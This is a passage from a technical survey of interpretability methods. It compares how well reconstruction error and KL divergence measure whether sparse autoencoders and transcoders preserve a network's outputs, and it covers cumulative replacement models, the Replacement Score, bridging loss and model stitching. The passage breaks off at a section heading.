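The bound was loose even in a very shallow case that Kůr and colleagues tested. They cut ResNet-50, an image classifier, near its end, where everything after the cut was linear and they could compute L directly. The actual output error was about a quarter of the bound when they cut just before the final layer, and about a tenth when they cut slightly earlier. They attribute the gap mainly to most of the errors lying in directions to which the rest of the network was insensitive. At the earlier cut, errors at different places in the image also partly cancelled when the network averaged over them.

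### What a small error costs

To estimate the change in outputs rather than its maximum, we need to know how g responds to errors in each direction. Let d = ĥ − h be the activation error, and let p be the original network's output probabilities. Let J be the Jacobian, the matrix of changes in each logit per unit change in each activation. For small errors, the logits shift by δ ≈ Jd.

When the logits shift by δ, the new probabilities are proportional to p_i exp(δ_i). Substituting these into the definition of KL divergence gives

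KL = ln(Σ p_i exp(δ_i)) − Σ p_i δ_i.

For small δ, the logarithm is approximately the average of δ under p plus half its variance. The average cancels against the last term, which leaves half the variance of the logit shifts. In matrix form,

KL ≈ ½ δᵀFδ ≈ ½ dᵀJᵀFJd, with F = diag(p) − ppᵀ.

Here diag(p) is the matrix with the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The expression is quadratic in the error, so doubling the error quadruples the expression's value. An error that raises every logit by the same amount gives a value of zero, because it doesn't change the probabilities.

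In a network with two outputs, each with probability 0.5, F has 0.25 on the diagonal and −0.25 off it, and the formula reduces to one eighth of the squared change in the logit difference. If an error of length 1 along one direction shifts that difference by 0.8, the formula gives 0.64/8 = 0.08 nats (the exact figure is 0.078). An error of length 1 along a direction that leaves both logits unchanged gives 0 nats, even though the squared error is 1 in both cases.

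The same error also affects the output by different amounts on different inputs. If the original gave its first output a probability of 0.99, a shift of 0.8 in the logit difference would produce a KL divergence of only about 0.003 nats.

We can now compare squared error with KL over a whole dataset. Suppose for simplicity that the matrix JᵀFJ is the same for every input. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in activation space, each with a sensitivity mᵢ. If eᵢ is the mean squared error along direction i, then

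squared error = Σ eᵢ, while average KL ≈ ½ Σ mᵢeᵢ.

Total squared error is the sum of the squared errors along each direction, and KL is a weighted sum of the same terms. If two SAEs spread their errors over the directions in the same proportions, the one with half the squared error has half the KL. If the proportions differ, the SAE with the larger squared error can have the smaller KL.

The approximation holds only for small errors, and SAE errors are not always small. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, pushed activations of the small GPT-2 language model progressively further along fixed directions. KL typically stayed nearly flat at first, then rose roughly in a straight line, and a quadratic cannot describe that shape over the whole range. The formula explains why direction matters, but finding the actual KL of an SAE still requires splicing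 it into the model.

### Where reconstruction error predicts output change

In practice, the proportions are often stable enough for squared error to be useful. In the ResNet-50 experiment, Kůr and colleagues fitted five kinds of autoencoder with 5, 25 or 50 concepts each. The ratio of output error to the bound was almost the same for every kind and size. The cut fixed the constant L, so the reconstruction error alone would have predicted the output error quite well.

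Language models show a similar pattern within a family of SAEs. When Gao and colleagues held the number of active features fixed and varied only the size of the SAE, both KL divergence and the loss increase followed a clean power law in the squared error. Measurements from a few SAEs in such a family can therefore be used to estimate the KL of another from its squared error. But the relationship did not hold in some cases, such as when they changed the number of features a trained SAE was allowed to use.

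Given the formula, one reason to hold sparsity fixed is that sparser SAEs may distribute their errors differently. Lee and Heimersheim found evidence for this in GPT-2 by moving activations equal distances along the error directions of SAEs of different sparsity. For conventionally trained SAEs, moving along the sparser SAEs' error directions changed the predictions more. A sparse SAE can therefore have a higher KL than one would predict from its squared error using the relationship found in denser SAEs.

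In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) fitted a linear map to predict the error vector from the original activations, using SAEs trained on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. The map accounted for 15% to 72% of the error's variance, depending on the SAE. They called the predicted part the linear error and the remainder the nonlinear error.

When Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each part, the one trained on the nonlinear error reconstructed its target less well and had less interpretable features. But when they inserted the parts into the forward pass, each raised the loss in proportion to its size. This supports squared error as a rough guide, because two apparently different kinds of error raised the loss by about the same amount per unit. However, each part mixes a great many directions, so the two parts can have the same average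 effect even if the effects of individual directions vary widely.

They also found that large and small SAEs mostly do poorly on the same tokens. This may help explain the power law, because if a larger SAE makes the same kinds of mistakes on the same inputs, little changes except the size of the error.

### Where the two come apart

The relationship between squared error and loss depends on the training method. Gao and colleagues found that, with 128 active features and the same squared error, TopK SAEs gave a lower loss than SAEs with other activation functions. TopK did better than the standard ReLU design on both measures, so squared error ranked these two correctly but understated the difference in loss.

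Where the SAE is spliced in matters more. Gemma Scope has SAEs for three sites in each layer: the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. Lieberum and colleagues report that FVU is about the same at all three, but the loss increase is consistently higher at the residual stream. They attribute this to the residual stream carrying everything the earlier layers have computed, whereas a single MLP or attention layer contributes only a small fraction of it.

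Suppose the residual stream has a variance of 100 and an MLP output has a variance of 1. An FVU of 0.1 then means a squared error of 10 in the residual stream and 0.1 in the MLP output. If both errors lie in equally sensitive directions, the formula gives a KL 100 times as high for the residual stream error. The FVU is the same in both cases because it divides each error by the variance at its own site. When comparing SAEs at different sites, a lower FVU therefore does not necessarily mean outputs closer to the original's.

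### Are SAE errors worse than random ones?

In March 2024, Wes Gurnee reported that SAEs err in unusually harmful directions. Replacing GPT-2's activations with SAE reconstructions changed its predictions much more than moving the activations the same distance in a random direction. This was surprising because an SAE is supposed to preserve what the network uses.

Lee and Heimersheim repeated the comparison on about 2 million tokens and confirmed the result, but they questioned the baseline. A random direction is equally likely to point any way in activation space, whereas real activations vary much more in some dimensions than in others. They therefore built more realistic random errors by taking the difference between two real activations, or between two artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones.

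They also corrected an earlier attempt at a realistic baseline, which moved each activation towards another one. Doing so subtracts part of the original activation, and that subtraction alone has a large effect. Their new baselines used pairs of activations that did not include the one under test.

Compared with these baselines, the SAE errors no longer looked unusual. At layer 6, splicing in SAEs produced nearly the same KL as artificial errors of equal length, though the comparison varied considerably from layer to layer. Engels and colleagues say the follow-up work shows that the effect disappears, which is a little stronger than what Lee and Heimersheim report.

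The re-test removes a reason to think that SAEs are unusually bad, but squared error is still an unreliable measure of agreement. In both the original experiment and the re-test, errors of equal length affected the predictions differently depending on their direction.

### Massive activations

Real language models have layers much like the invented one in the last section, where one activation held 99% of the variance. Many models produce "massive activations", which are extremely large values in a few dimensions at a few tokens. Early layers write these values, and later attention layers use the affected tokens as "sinks", which receive attention by default. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that the first principal component alone held about 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers studied.

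If w is that component's share of the variance, the FVU splits exactly:

FVU = w × (FVU within the component) + (1 − w) × (FVU outside it).

SAEs reconstruct the dominant component almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero. For Qwen-2.5-7B, only 0.11% of the variance lies outside that component, and the SAEs left 33% of this remainder unexplained. The overall FVU is therefore 0.0011 × 0.33, or less than 0.0004. Reporting only that 99.96% of variance is explained would hide the SAEs' failure to explain a third of the variance outside the dominant component.

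Delisle and Tan measured both versions of FVU and the loss increase from splicing for nine models, using TopK SAEs with 64 active features at a middle layer.

| Model | FVU | FVU outside the first component | Loss increase (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.0004 | 0.330 | 0.115 |
| GPT-2 | 0.0044 | 0.141 | 0.081 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0083 | 0.255 | 0.089 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.0086 | 0.227 | 0.108 |
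| Pythia-160M | 0.0103 | 0.149 | 0.159 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.0128 | 0.284 | 0.238 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.0204 | 0.113 | 0.176 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.0467 | 0.208 | 0.089 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0667 | 0.217 | 0.080 |

Gemma-2-9B has the highest FVU in the table and the smallest loss increase. Across the nine models, the rank correlation between FVU and loss increase is −0.08, or 0.15 using the FVU outside the first component. Nine models are too few for a precise estimate, and they differ in much besides their SAEs, including how sensitive their later layers are. Still, a lower FVU on one model than on another is no reason to expect a smaller loss increase.

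Comparisons within one model avoid that difficulty. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on "whitened" activations, rescaled so that the principal components have more nearly equal variance, and undid the rescaling before splicing. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAE trained this way had 2.4 times the overall FVU of the one trained on unwhitened activations, but splicing it in gave a lower loss (2.465 nats rather than 2.505).

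Leaving the dominant component out of the score would have worked on Qwen but not on GPT-2. Whitening reduced the FVU outside that component on both models, from 0.32 to 0.20 on Qwen and from 0.137 to 0.134 on GPT-2, but GPT-2's loss rose from 4.114 to 4.136 nats.

The dominant component can strongly affect the outputs. In another test, Delisle and Tan trained an SAE on data without the tokens that have massive activations. It reconstructed GPT-2's ordinary tokens slightly better than the standard SAE did, with an FVU of 0.093 against 0.094. But it reconstructed the massive activations badly, and the spliced model's loss over all tokens was 5.32 nats instead of 4.11.

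The choice of tokens can also greatly change the FVU of a single SAE. One published SAE for the Qwen3-8B base model had an FVU of 1.02 over all tokens, which is worse than always returning the mean. When Delisle and Tan excluded the 0.8% of tokens with the largest activations, the FVU dropped to 0.24. The SAE's developers had also filtered such tokens from its training data. An FVU is hard to interpret without knowing which tokens it covers and whether the activations were normalised first.

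As a fix, they propose removing the first component before training the SAE and adding it back exactly to the reconstruction. The SAE then has to reconstruct only the remaining variance, so one direction no longer dominates its training error. This reduced the loss increase in all nine models, by 44% for Qwen and by 0.6% to 11% for the others.

### Training on the outputs

Training an SAE to match the model's outputs, instead of minimizing squared error, would bring little benefit if squared error were a good substitute for functional agreement. Braun, Taylor and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 small in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024). At each training step, they spliced the SAE's reconstruction into the model, ran the remaining layers and adjusted the SAE to reduce the KL divergence from the original model's predictions. The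 model's weights stayed frozen. The objective kept a sparsity penalty but dropped the squared error at the SAE's layer.

They also trained a second version to match the original's activations at all later layers as well as its outputs. The table gives the loss increase for SAEs of roughly similar sparsity, with the number of active features in brackets. The original model's loss was 3.139 nats.

| Layer | Trained on squared error | Trained on KL | Trained on KL and later activations |
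|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.101 (18) | 0.043 (19) | 0.039 (18) |
| 6 | 0.228 (43) | 0.099 (40) | 0.124 (37) |
| 10 | 0.202 (75) | 0.131 (62) | 0.144 (70) |

At layer 6, both new versions increased the loss by less than 45% as much as the conventional SAE did, over a wide range of sparsity levels. For a loss increase of about 0.145 nats, the conventional SAE needed 69 active features and the one trained on KL needed 28. The new training took 2 to 3.5 times as long, but giving the conventional SAE more features or twice the data did not noticeably close the gap.

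The SAE trained only on KL divergence had much higher squared reconstruction error than the conventional one at every layer from the splice onwards, even when both increased the loss by the same amount. The SAE that was also trained to match later activations had error close to the conventional SAE's at the later layers, but higher error at the splice layer. In both cases, anyone judging only by the reconstruction error at that layer would have overestimated how far the outputs were from the original network's.

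These SAEs had evidently learned to make errors that had little effect on the network's output. Lee and Heimersheim tested this by moving activations along the error directions of SAEs trained on KL. The predictions hardly changed until the distance reached about 50, and then KL climbed steeply. Two real activations at that layer are about 82 apart on average, so the insensitive region is large. But it is bounded, and the small-error formula does not show where the boundary lies.

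Braun and colleagues anticipate the objection that an SAE trained on KL is bound to do well on KL. They reply that an explanation ought to account for the network's performance, so it makes sense to train for that directly. Their reply seems right for functional agreement, because KL on fresh text from the same source is the quantity we want to know. But a low KL doesn't show that the spliced network computes its answers the way the original does, which is why they made their second version.

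Karvonen asked how much of this training is necessary. He trained SAEs on squared error as usual and switched to a mixture of squared error and KL for only the last 25 million tokens, or 0.5% to 10% of a typical training run. He rescaled the KL term at every step to equal the squared error, so that neither dominated. On Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, this reduced the increase in loss by 20% to 50%. It usually matched or beat training on the mixture from the start, and took about half the time.

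According to Karvonen, training on KL alone tends to increase the squared error, because many different activations can lead to the same predictions, whereas the mixture improves the predictions with little harm to reconstruction. At the sparsest setting, with 20 active features, the short fine-tune did worse than full training and had not fully converged.

He also tried other repairs, such as adding a small linear correction after the SAE. Each reduced the loss increase on its own, but combining them helped little more. A rank-2 adjustment to the SAE's weights, which acts along only two directions, captured more than half of the benefit. He infers that SAEs trained on squared error share an easily corrected source of error. In terms of the formula, a few sensitive directions may account for much of the KL while contributing little to the squared error, though he did not test that explanation.

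*Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes training small adjustments to a language model while keeping the SAE fixed. In one set of tests, the adjustments applied only to layers after the SAE, so its inputs and reconstructions, and therefore the FVU, stayed exactly the same. The loss increase still shrank. This isolates the effect of the later layers more cleanly than any comparison between SAEs. However, it does not make the SAE a better surrogate for the original network, because the layers after the SAE have changed.

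Karvonen's fine-tuned SAEs had a lower loss increase, but their results on a wider benchmark were mixed. Some scores rose, including one for how well single features match known concepts, while others fell, including one for removing a spurious correlation from a classifier.

### The loss-recovered percentage

Many papers report these results as "loss recovered", which equals 1 minus the ratio of the SAE's loss increase to the loss increase from zeroing the layer. Zeroing the residual stream increases the loss so much that very different SAEs get similar percentages. If zeroing layer 6 of GPT-2 increased the loss by 7 nats (an illustrative figure), the conventional SAE in the table above, with a loss increase of 0.228 nats, would recover 96.7% of the loss. The one trained on KL would recover 98.6%, even though its loss increase of 0.099 nats is less than half as large.

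The percentage is also misleading when we compare sites. If zeroing an MLP output raises the loss by 0.2 nats, an SAE there that adds 0.1 nats recovers 50% of the loss. An SAE at the residual stream that adds the same 0.1 nats recovers 98.6%, although both spliced networks predict the text equally well.

Gao and colleagues propose a more demanding measure, the computation needed to train a language model to the same loss as the spliced one. Their largest SAE recovers 98.2% of GPT-4's loss by the usual formula, but splicing it in gives GPT-4 the loss of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's training computation. Like the loss increase, this measures how good the predictions are, not how closely they match the original model's.

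## Replacing many layers at once

When researchers splice an SAE into one layer, the original network still computes every later layer. Following a computation from the prompt to the output requires a surrogate at every layer. Each surrogate after the first then receives activations that earlier surrogates have altered, and a score measured on the original's activations doesn't show how well a surrogate works on those altered inputs.

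### From transcoders to a replacement model

SAEs are awkward for tracing computations because they describe the activations at one point but don't explain how the MLPs work. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, point out that an SAE feature is typically a combination of many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so a researcher would have to account for all of them to learn how one feature affects a later one.

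A transcoder avoids this by imitating the MLP. It has the same form as an SAE, but its output T(x) predicts the MLP's output M(x) from the MLP's input x. Training minimises ‖T(x) − M(x)‖² plus a sparsity penalty. Each active feature adds a fixed direction to the residual stream, scaled by its activation, and researchers can calculate directly how strongly that direction activates a later feature.

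*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) found transcoder features significantly more interpretable than those of SAEs trained on the same model and data. It also proposed a "skip transcoder", which adds a linear function of its input to the output. Shabalin and Piotrowski mention another advantage of transcoders over SAEs trained on MLP outputs, a lower KL divergence at a similar FVU.

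In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can write to its own layer and to every later one. Ameisen and colleagues compute the features at layer ℓ from the residual stream x_ℓ, and predict that layer's MLP output from the features of all layers so far:

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = V_{1→ℓ} a₁ + V_{2→ℓ} a₂ + … + V_{ℓ→ℓ} a_ℓ

JumpReLU sets any value below a learned threshold to zero. Training minimises the squared error of ŷ_ℓ, summed over layers, plus a sparsity penalty. One feature can then replace a chain of similar features in successive layers, which shortens the explanation, though the original network may not compute its output that way.

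To run the full replacement model on a prompt:

1. Run the original's attention at the first layer as usual.
2. Compute the layer's features from the current residual stream.
3. Add ŷ₁ to the residual stream in place of the MLP's output.
4. Run the next attention layer on the result, compute that layer's features and add ŷ₂.
5. Continue to the last layer and read off the predictions.

### How errors build up

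To see what per-layer scores miss, leave out attention and let each MLP add its output to the residual stream. The original computes x_{ℓ+1} = x_ℓ + M_ℓ(x_ℓ), while the replacement, with an ordinary transcoder at each layer, computes x̂_{ℓ+1} = x̂_ℓ + T_ℓ(x̂_ℓ). If e_ℓ = x̂_ℓ − x_ℓ is the error on entering layer ℓ, subtracting the two gives

e_{ℓ+1} = e_ℓ + r_ℓ + s_ℓ,

where

- r_ℓ = T_ℓ(x_ℓ) − M_ℓ(x_ℓ) is the transcoder's error on the original's activations;
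- s_ℓ = T_ℓ(x̂_ℓ) − T_ℓ(x_ℓ) is the change in the transcoder's output caused by the altered input.

FVU measured on the original's activations depends only on r_ℓ. It leaves out s_ℓ, which can make the inherited error shrink or grow.

Suppose that along one direction the original network's activation is 10 at every layer, and that each MLP corrects half of any deviation, so M(x) = −0.5(x − 10). The table compares three possible transcoders for these MLPs, all of which correctly output zero when x is 10. Suppose also that an earlier surrogate introduces an error of 0.1, and that the same transcoder runs at each of the next ten layers.

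| Transcoder | Squared error on the original's activations | Error after ten layers |
|---|---|---|
| T(x) = −0.5(x − 10), same as the MLP | 0 | 0.0001 |
| T(x) = 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| T(x) = 0.5(x − 10) | 0 | 5.8 |

Training on the original's activations cannot distinguish these transcoders. Real activations do vary, so training on them constrains a transcoder more, but the constraint is still weakest in directions where the original's activations vary little.

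Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, tested this in CLIP, which classifies images by matching them to text. Its vision transformer treats each patch of an image as a token and adds a "class token", whose final vector represents the whole image. The researchers trained cross-layer transcoders on the original model's activations, then used them to replace more and more of its 12 MLPs, starting from the last. The results below are for 100 ImageNet classes and the ViT-B/32 model, where the transcoder's average FVU was about 0.10.

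| MLPs replaced | Accuracy, replaced for all tokens | Accuracy, replaced for the class token only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.4% | 80.4% |
| Last 2 | 80.6% | 80.7% |
| Last 5 | 80.4% | 80.7% |
| Last 9 | 75.4% | 80.8% |
| All 12 | 68.9% | 80.9% |

Replacing MLPs for the class token alone is an easy test, because the original MLPs still process every image patch. Per-layer transcoders reached 70.1% accuracy when they replaced everything, about the same as cross-layer transcoders.

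Poor reconstruction of the early layers does not seem to explain the drop. On another dataset, CIFAR-100, the transcoder reconstructed the first and last layers almost perfectly and did worst around layers 7 to 9 (counting from 0). Yet replacing layers 7 to 11 left accuracy at 62.1%, slightly above the original's 61.7%, while extending the replacement back to layer 0 lowered it to 51.1%. An error in an early layer can grow through more layers and spread between patches through attention.

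The average per-layer FVU was still somewhat useful for ranking sparsity methods. Chatzoudis and colleagues tested three methods on two models and three datasets. In 14 of the 18 pairwise comparisons between methods on the same model and dataset, the method with the lower FVU kept the higher accuracy. But FVU was a poor guide to how much accuracy was lost. With one sparsity method on the COCO dataset, FVU was about 0.106 for both models, but full replacement lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points in one model and 9.4 in the other.

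These figures are accuracies, so they can miss differences between the two networks' predictions. Replacing the last five layers on CIFAR-100 with another sparsity method raised accuracy by 1.2 points, so at least 1.2% of the predictions changed.

### Measured agreement in language models

Ameisen and colleagues report that their largest cross-layer transcoder for an 18-layer language model matched the original's most likely next token on 50% of prompts. This top-1 agreement rose with the number of features, and was higher than for per-layer transcoders or for the original's own neurons with small activations set to zero.

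Ameisen and colleagues kept only prompts where the original network predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. This removes easy tokens, on which even a crude surrogate would probably agree, so agreement on ordinary text could well be higher. But it also removes the original's mistakes, which may be harder for a surrogate to reproduce than its correct answers.

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, report much higher agreement on an easier task. They wanted to know what changes when a developer fine-tunes a base model into a reasoning model, which writes out long chains of thought before answering. Their replacement model keeps the reasoning model's attention layers but uses the base model's MLPs, and adds a transcoder beside each MLP to supply the difference:

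output at each layer = M_base(x) + T(x)

The replacement matched DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 28-layer reasoning model, on 90.8% of next tokens in text written by that model, using an average of 10 active features per token. With an average of 0.1 active features per token, it still matched on 86.4%.

The base model alone agreed with the reasoning model on 60.8% of tokens, since many tokens are easy to predict. Combining the reasoning model's attention layers with the base model's MLPs, without adapters, raised agreement to 71.5%. To estimate a practical upper limit, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned all the MLP weights to match the reasoning model's predictions, and reached 91.5%. The adapters therefore achieved nearly all the improvement they could reasonably have made, but most of the agreement was present without them.

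| Study | Parts still computed by ordinary network layers | Test inputs | Result with every layer replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | attention | prompts the original got right with under 80% confidence | 50% top-1 agreement |
| Hu and colleagues | attention and the base model's MLPs | text written by the original | 86% to 91% top-1 agreement |
| Chatzoudis and colleagues | attention | images from 100 ImageNet classes | 69% accuracy, against the original's 80% |

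The difference between 50% and 91% is weak evidence about which training method is better, because the surrogates replace different amounts of the network and are given different inputs. A fair comparison would need the same original network, the same text and a baseline with the transcoders removed.

Hu and colleagues also had their replacement models write whole answers. This is a harder test than predicting the next token of an existing text, because each generated token becomes part of the input for the next, so errors can build up across tokens as well as layers. Their answers stayed coherent for thousands of tokens. The replacement for a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model nearly matched the original's accuracy on mathematics and science benchmarks.

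### The local replacement model agrees by construction

With agreement at only 50%, Ameisen and colleagues did not use the full replacement model to explain individual predictions. They built a *local* replacement model for each prompt. It reuses the attention patterns that the original computed on that prompt, along with the divisors from its normalisation steps. It also adds a stored error term to each layer's reconstruction:

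ε_ℓ = M_ℓ(x_ℓ) − ŷ_ℓ

At the first layer, the reconstruction plus ε₁ equals the original MLP's output exactly. The second layer therefore receives the original's activations, and adding ε₂ makes its output exact too. The same holds for every later layer, so the local model's predictions are identical to the original's.

They would also be identical if the transcoder always returned zero, because the error terms would then contain the entire output of every MLP. Perfect agreement on the prompt is therefore not evidence that the transcoder approximates the MLPs well.

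The local model is useful because, with attention and normalisation held fixed, the input to each feature is a sum of separate contributions from earlier features, token embeddings and error terms. Researchers draw these contributions as an attribution graph. To check a graph, Ameisen and colleagues perturbed the original network along a feature's direction and looked at whether later features and the output changed as the graph predicted. The effects generally matched the predictions qualitatively, with some deviations. They compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and becomes less accurate farther from that point.

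Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, applied the same approach to FLUX.1[schnell], a diffusion model that makes an image by removing noise in steps. They trained separate transcoders for the image and text parts of each block they studied, and gave them the number of the current denoising step. Without the step number, the text transcoders had twice the error or needed several times as many active features. The local replacement model again leaves the network's output unchanged on the input it was built for.

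Mazur and colleagues tested their graphs by strengthening or suppressing features and looking at the final image. In these tests, a transcoder ran only in the MLP that contained the chosen feature, and the original network computed everything else. The tests can therefore show that a feature affects the image, but errors from many transcoders don't build up in them, so they give no figure comparable to the 50% for language models.

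### The Replacement Score

A local model's outputs always match the original's, so researchers need another way to measure how much its features contribute. Ameisen and colleagues introduced the Replacement Score, which estimates how much of the influence on the output runs through features rather than error terms. The calculation takes the absolute value of every contribution in the attribution graph and rescales the contributions into each node so that they add up to 1. Every path traced back from the output ends at either a token embedding or an error term, and its weight is the product of the rescaled contributions along it. The score is the share of the total weight on paths that end at token embeddings.

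Suppose 60% of the contributions to an output come from a feature, 10% directly from token embeddings and 30% from error terms. If the feature gets 70% of its input from token embeddings and 30% from earlier error terms, the score is 0.10 + 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.52.

Shabalin and Piotrowski measured median scores on short prompts for publicly released transcoders. In the Gemma 3 family, the score fell from 0.62 for the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.49 for the 27-billion-parameter model. In the largest model, about half of the traced influence came from parts of the computation that the transcoders did not reconstruct. The score describes the local model, whose outputs match the original's whatever the score is, so 0.49 does not mean that the full replacement model would agree with the original half the time. Shabalin and Piotrowski group the score with FVU as a measure of reconstruction.

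### Lower KL with a worse reconstruction

In October 2026, Shabalin and Piotrowski showed that a surrogate can predict the original network's outputs better than transcoders do, while reconstructing its MLPs less accurately. Their surrogate uses the original's neurons instead of newly learned features. For each token, it keeps the k neurons with the largest absolute activations in each MLP (k = 32, 64 or 128), sets the others to zero and applies the MLP's original output weights.

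On its own, this surrogate performed poorly on Gemma 3 4B, with an FVU above 1 and a high KL divergence. This is consistent with Ameisen and colleagues' earlier finding that neurons do worse than transcoders on both measures. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that the extra normalisation Gemma 3 applies after each MLP probably causes the high FVU.

They then trained a linear correction for each layer, ŷ = Wy + b, starting with W as the identity. KL fell below that of the transcoders, while FVU remained substantially higher. Next they added a linear function of the MLP's input, as in a skip transcoder, and then an extra learned contribution from each active neuron. These additions lowered FVU but didn't improve KL. The same pattern appeared in the Gemma, Qwen and Llama models they tested.

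The paper is inconsistent about how far FVU fell. Its main text says the additions close some of the gap to transcoders, but in its appendix, the transcoders' FVU lies between those of the linear correction alone and the version with the added function of the input, which would mean the additions close the gap completely. Either way, FVU improved but KL did not.

Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders learn improves reconstruction but does not affect the model's behaviour. However, the comparison's design gives the neurons an advantage. The corrections were trained on a mixture of FVU and KL, whereas standard transcoders are trained on reconstruction and sparsity. As the results for SAEs showed, a little training on KL can considerably reduce the effect on the outputs. The corrections were also trained on FineWeb, the web text used in the evaluation, while the transcoders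 that Shabalin and Piotrowski trained themselves used a different dataset. A fairer test would give the transcoders the same linear correction, trained in the same way. The current experiment shows that KL and FVU can rank two surrogates in opposite orders, but not that neurons are inherently the better basis for a replacement model.

Unequal training is less of a problem for the comparison of four transcoders with 32 active features each, because none of them trained on KL. The baseline starts from random weights, while the other three start with their features pointing along the original network's neurons. Two of those three also have constraints that tie features to neurons.

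| Transcoder for Gemma 3 4B | FVU | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.195 | 1.29 |
| Started from neuron directions | 0.209 | 1.16 |
| Pulled towards combinations of a few neurons | 0.213 | 1.38 |
| Each feature active only when its assigned neuron is | 0.221 | 1.15 |

The transcoder with the highest FVU had the lowest KL, but the differences are modest, and some may reflect chance variation between training runs. The FVU figures are for layer 22. The paper does not state how many layers were replaced for the KL figures. It was probably all of them, since the researchers trained five kinds of transcoder at every layer and the KL exceeds 1 nat, which would be a very large effect for replacing a single MLP.

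Two transcoders released for the same model in Google's Gemma Scope 2 differ in sparsity. The denser one had a third less FVU (0.106 versus 0.156) and almost three quarters less KL (1.23 versus 4.59 nats). Here FVU ranked the two correctly by KL but gave little indication of how much their KL would differ.

### Responding to changes in the input

Shabalin and Piotrowski also checked whether transcoders respond to small changes in their input the same way the MLP does. They compared the MLP's input-to-output Jacobian with the transcoder's, which is built from the features active on the given token. They used *Jacobian alignment*, a measure from Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, which is the cosine similarity between the two matrices after each is flattened into a vector.

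At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the alignment was about 0.3. Nearly all of it came from "neuron features", whose input and output weights both closely match those of a single neuron in the original MLP. These features alone gave about 0.3, and the rest gave about 0.05.

A sparse surrogate cannot reach a perfect score of 1, because a few dozen features cannot reproduce every direction in which the MLP responds. The pruned neurons are a better standard of comparison. Without any learned correction, they matched or exceeded the transcoder in the later layers, where their lead across six released Gemma transcoders was typically 0.1 to 0.2. They were also fairly close to the highest alignment possible at that sparsity. This result does not depend on training with KL, so it is clearer evidence for neurons than the comparison of replacement models.

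The alignment figure is also relevant to how errors build up. For a small inherited error e_ℓ, the transcoder's reaction s_ℓ is approximately its Jacobian times e_ℓ. If the Jacobian differs from the MLP's, the transcoder may fail to correct an error that the MLP would have corrected, as in the example with activations of 10. This could partly explain why good per-layer scores do not guarantee that full replacement works well, but Shabalin and Piotrowski did not test whether better alignment slows the growth of errors.

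### The bridging loss

One remedy is to train all the surrogates together on the final output. But their errors can cancel. If one surrogate adds 1 too much to an activation and the next adds 1 too little, the complete replacement model gives the right output even though neither surrogate matches the layer it replaced.

Hu and colleagues trained their adapters with an additional "bridging loss" that exposes such cases. It borrows an idea from work on linking ordinary transformers to versions with mostly zero weights. For every layer ℓ, it runs two mixed networks:

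- The replacement model computes the activations up to layer ℓ, and the original's remaining layers turn them into predictions.
- The original computes the activations up to layer ℓ, and the replacement's remaining layers turn them into predictions.

In both cases, the loss is the KL divergence from the original's predictions, summed over all layers. In the example, switching networks between the two faulty layers leaves an error of 1 in one direction and −1 in the other, so both mixed networks have a nonzero loss if that activation affects the output.

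Running the replacement's activations through the original's later layers amounts to a splicing test at every depth. Running the original's activations through the replacement's later layers checks that those layers work on correct inputs and do not depend on mistakes made by earlier layers. Hu and colleagues also kept a squared-error term for the activations and a KL term for the full replacement model.

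A network with L layers has 2^L possible mixtures of original and replaced layers, or about 268 million for the 28-layer model. The bridging loss covers only mixtures that switch between networks once. To check the trained adapters, Hu and colleagues replaced the first k layers, the last k layers or a single layer. KL was always lower than with all layers replaced, and it fell steadily as they replaced fewer. They infer that each adapter approximates its own layer and does not rely on later ones to correct its errors.

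Replacing the first or last k layers produces the same mixtures of original and replacement layers that the bridging loss trained, so good results are expected. Replacing a single middle layer is a more independent test because activations pass from the original network to the replacement and back, a mixture the bridging loss doesn't include.

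## Model stitching

The bridging loss can join original and replacement layers directly because both use the same coordinates. A separately trained student has its own coordinates, so the original's later layers can't use its activations directly. Model stitching trains a small map to translate the activations and then measures how well the joined network performs. Unlike CKA or Procrustes distance, the result depends on the back part g.

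To stitch the front of network A to the back of network B:

1. Freeze every weight in both networks.
2. Choose a layer in each. Let s(x) be A's activations there and h(x) be B's.
3. Insert a map T(s) = Ws + c, so that the joined network computes g(T(s(x))), where g is B's back part.
4. Train only W and c.
5. Compare the joined network's test error with B's.

The increase in error is the *stitching penalty*. If B misclassifies 6% of test images and the joined network misclassifies 8%, the penalty is 2 percentage points.

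In a convolutional image network, a layer has a vector of activations for each position in the image. T is then usually a "1×1 convolution", which applies the same W and c at every position, so it can mix the activations at one position but can't move information between positions. In a transformer, T applies the same map to every token.

Model stitching comes from *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (Lenc and Vedaldi, 2014), which appeared at a conference in 2015. Lenc and Vedaldi used stitching layers to test whether two networks capture the same visual information. They showed that some early layers of a network trained to recognise places were compatible with AlexNet, an image classifier.

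### The 2021 revivals

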